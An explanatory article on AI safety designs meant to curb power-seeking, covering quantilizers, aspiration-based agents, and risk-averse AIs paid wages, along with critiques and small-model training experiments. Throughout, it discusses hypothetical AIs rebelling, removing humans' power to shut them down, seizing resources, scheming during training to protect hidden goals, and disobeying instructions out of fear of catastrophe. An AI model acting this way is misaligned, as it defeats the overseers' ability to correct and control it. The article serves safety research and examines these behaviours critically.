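For tasks closer to what people already do, a language model could supply the trusted distribution, though the designers would still have to trust the model. *Explained simply quantilizers* includes a suggestion to have a model propose N actions and then choose at random from the best few. Taking the single best of 100 proposals has a similar limit, because it can't make any action more than 100 times as likely as it was in the model's distribution.

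### Aiming for a target

A quantilizer needs a utility function to rank its actions. Jobst Heitzig and his co-authors want to design agents without one. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* questions whether maximising any objective function would make a powerful AI behave morally. Their agents instead try to meet an aspiration, a target for the expected amount of something, without exceeding it.

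Suppose the designers want an 80% chance of getting the medicine. Queueing gives exactly that, while breaking in and tampering overshoot it. Endless checking and building a maximiser also overshoot it, so this agent has a reason to avoid them that a satisficer lacks. In a longer task, it would lower its target after good luck and raise it after bad luck, keeping the average where the designers set it.

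The target alone doesn't make the agent queue, because the agent could also meet an 80% target by breaking in about 81% of the time and otherwise going home. Members of the project therefore want explicit safety criteria, rather than chance, to decide among the plans that meet the target. A harmless plan also has to be able to meet the target. If the designers set it at 90%, queueing wouldn't be enough, and an agent that could only queue or break in would have to break in more than half the time.

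One critic replied that the problem is conflict between goals, not maximising. An AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips might expect people to shut it down, and removing their power to do so could be the surest way to get the paperclips. The risk of shutdown would matter less to an agent that needs only an 80% chance of success than to one that needs near certainty, but only if that risk is no higher than its target allows.

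### Risk-averse AIs

Capping the value of a task helps only if the agent actually values that task. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes a safeguard in case training gives an AI some other goal. Developers would train AIs to value extra resources, such as money and computing power, less and less as they get more. The developers would then pay the AIs for their work and let them spend the money largely as they liked. An AI that secretly wanted paperclips would have pay to lose if it rebelled, and little to gain from a risky attempt to seize power.

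Suppose an AI's utility from x units of resources is x/(x + 10), which rises with x but never reaches 1. A guaranteed 10 units gives a utility of 10/20 = 0.5. A 40% chance of 1,000 units gives an expected utility of 0.4 × 1,000/1,010, or about 0.396, so the AI takes the guaranteed 10. It would do the same however large the uncertain prize, because a 40% chance of any amount has an expected utility below 0.4. An AI whose utility is proportional to resources would take the gamble, because a 40% chance of 1,000 units has an expected value of 400 units.

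Thornley and MacAskill recommend a different formula with the same general shape:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. If the AI cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised. Rebelling is worth at most 0.5, so cooperation is better if 0.51 × u(payment) is more than 0.5. This takes a payment of about $394. As a regular wage, Thornley and MacAskill put it at about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe.

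This directly limits the value of a subgoal. A few hundred dollars gives an AI with this utility function nearly all the value it can get from resources, so seizing the power grid adds very little.

With this formula, becoming rich doesn't make the AI keener to gamble, and it would refuse a long series of independent gambles if it would refuse each one separately. Thornley and MacAskill therefore think that a reflective AI would have no obvious reason to abandon these preferences. The preferences also fit expected-utility theory, which one author cited as a difference from quantilizers in a reply in the comments on the newsletter of Forethought, the organisation that published the proposal. The same author added that nobody has settled how to train a quantilizer.

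Risk-averse AIs could still do risky work for other people. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but their employers design bonuses that encourage them to take risks with the fund's. Payment could also persuade a misaligned AI to do work that makes rebellion harder. If the work lowers its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, a risk-averse AI would need to be paid $1.99, while an AI without risk aversion would want almost 2% of the universe.

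Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With the formula above, it cooperates, but it would steal the $10 if the 0.01 in the formula were above about 0.07. Even the right amount of risk aversion wouldn't protect the tissue samples in the laboratory freezer, because switching off the freezer gives the agent a small gain at little risk.

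### When rebellion is almost certain to work

Payments deter an AI only if it thinks it is more likely to be paid than to take over. If it gives itself a 52% chance of taking over and a 51% chance of being paid, no payment is large enough to deter it. Thornley and MacAskill accept that such deals may not deter extremely powerful AIs. They hope developers can make deals with weaker AIs first, paying them to reveal their real goals and do safety research.

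Critics worry that this only delays a takeover until it is more likely to succeed. In the LessWrong discussion *Risk averse AIs*, a commenter named Ryan argued that failed attempts by less cautious AIs would give the world much stronger evidence of danger than an AI's confession in return for payment. Thornley replied that an AI would need some real chance of winning before it tried, perhaps more than 1%, and that this was a large risk to take for a warning. He also thought people might dismiss a failed attempt as a bug or one company's mistake. Ryan still leaned towards risk-averse AIs if developers could choose, but with "some big discounts".

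Alex Mallen, another participant, worried about work that is hard to judge, such as safety research. If developers have to pay for good work, they can get only work as good as they can measure. Thornley's answer is that developers can promise a bonus and pay it years later, once they can tell whether the work was good. In one calculation in the paper, delaying the $394 payment by five years raises it to about $633.

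### Losses without a limit

The recommended formula caps gains but not losses. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI whose goal is to have more blue paperclips and fewer red ones, and which applies the formula to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. An outcome with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones scores about −485 million, while no number of blue ones can score more than 1. The AI would therefore give up any number of nearly certain blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome.

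If the AI cared about human welfare in this way, it might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. It might even try to cause human extinction to prevent something worse. Thornley and MacAskill advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare. They think such risk aversion fits better with following instructions within fixed constraints.

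They also argue that fear of catastrophe is no reason for an AI to rebel if its wages would let it soften the catastrophe. In their example, the AI faces a 20% risk of 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling has a 50% chance of success, which reduces the risk to 10%. Cooperating leaves the risk at 20%, but in 51% of those cases the AI has been able to buy 394 blue paperclips. The chance of the worst outcome, a catastrophe without the blue paperclips, is then 9.8%, so the AI cooperates. This result depends on the AI being paid even in a catastrophe and being able to spend the money.

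### Can training produce it?

Developers can train an AI on small gambles but not on a real chance to take over the world. Thornley and several colleagues tested how far risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to much larger ones. They trained small language models on choices with prizes of up to $100, then offered them imaginary prizes larger than the world economy. One model chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the best methods.

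In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained two Gemma models and two Qwen models using a description of a character instead of gambles. The short, first-person description included lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of each model wrote answers without being given the description. A second copy, which was given it, scored how likely it would have been to write the same answers, and training moved the first copy towards answers that the second scored as likely.

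On the standard questions, both Gemma models came close to the copy that could see the description, and the Qwen models improved much less. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, the best Qwen versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. For Gemma, training on gambles worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

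These tests measure what a model chooses in an imaginary situation. A scheming AI, which behaves well in training to protect a hidden goal, could give the right answers and still rebel later. Thornley and MacAskill hope that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can scheme, but they describe this as speculation.

As a side effect, the character training made all four models favor immediate rewards more. If that carried over to real payments, a bonus due in five years would do less to motivate careful safety research.
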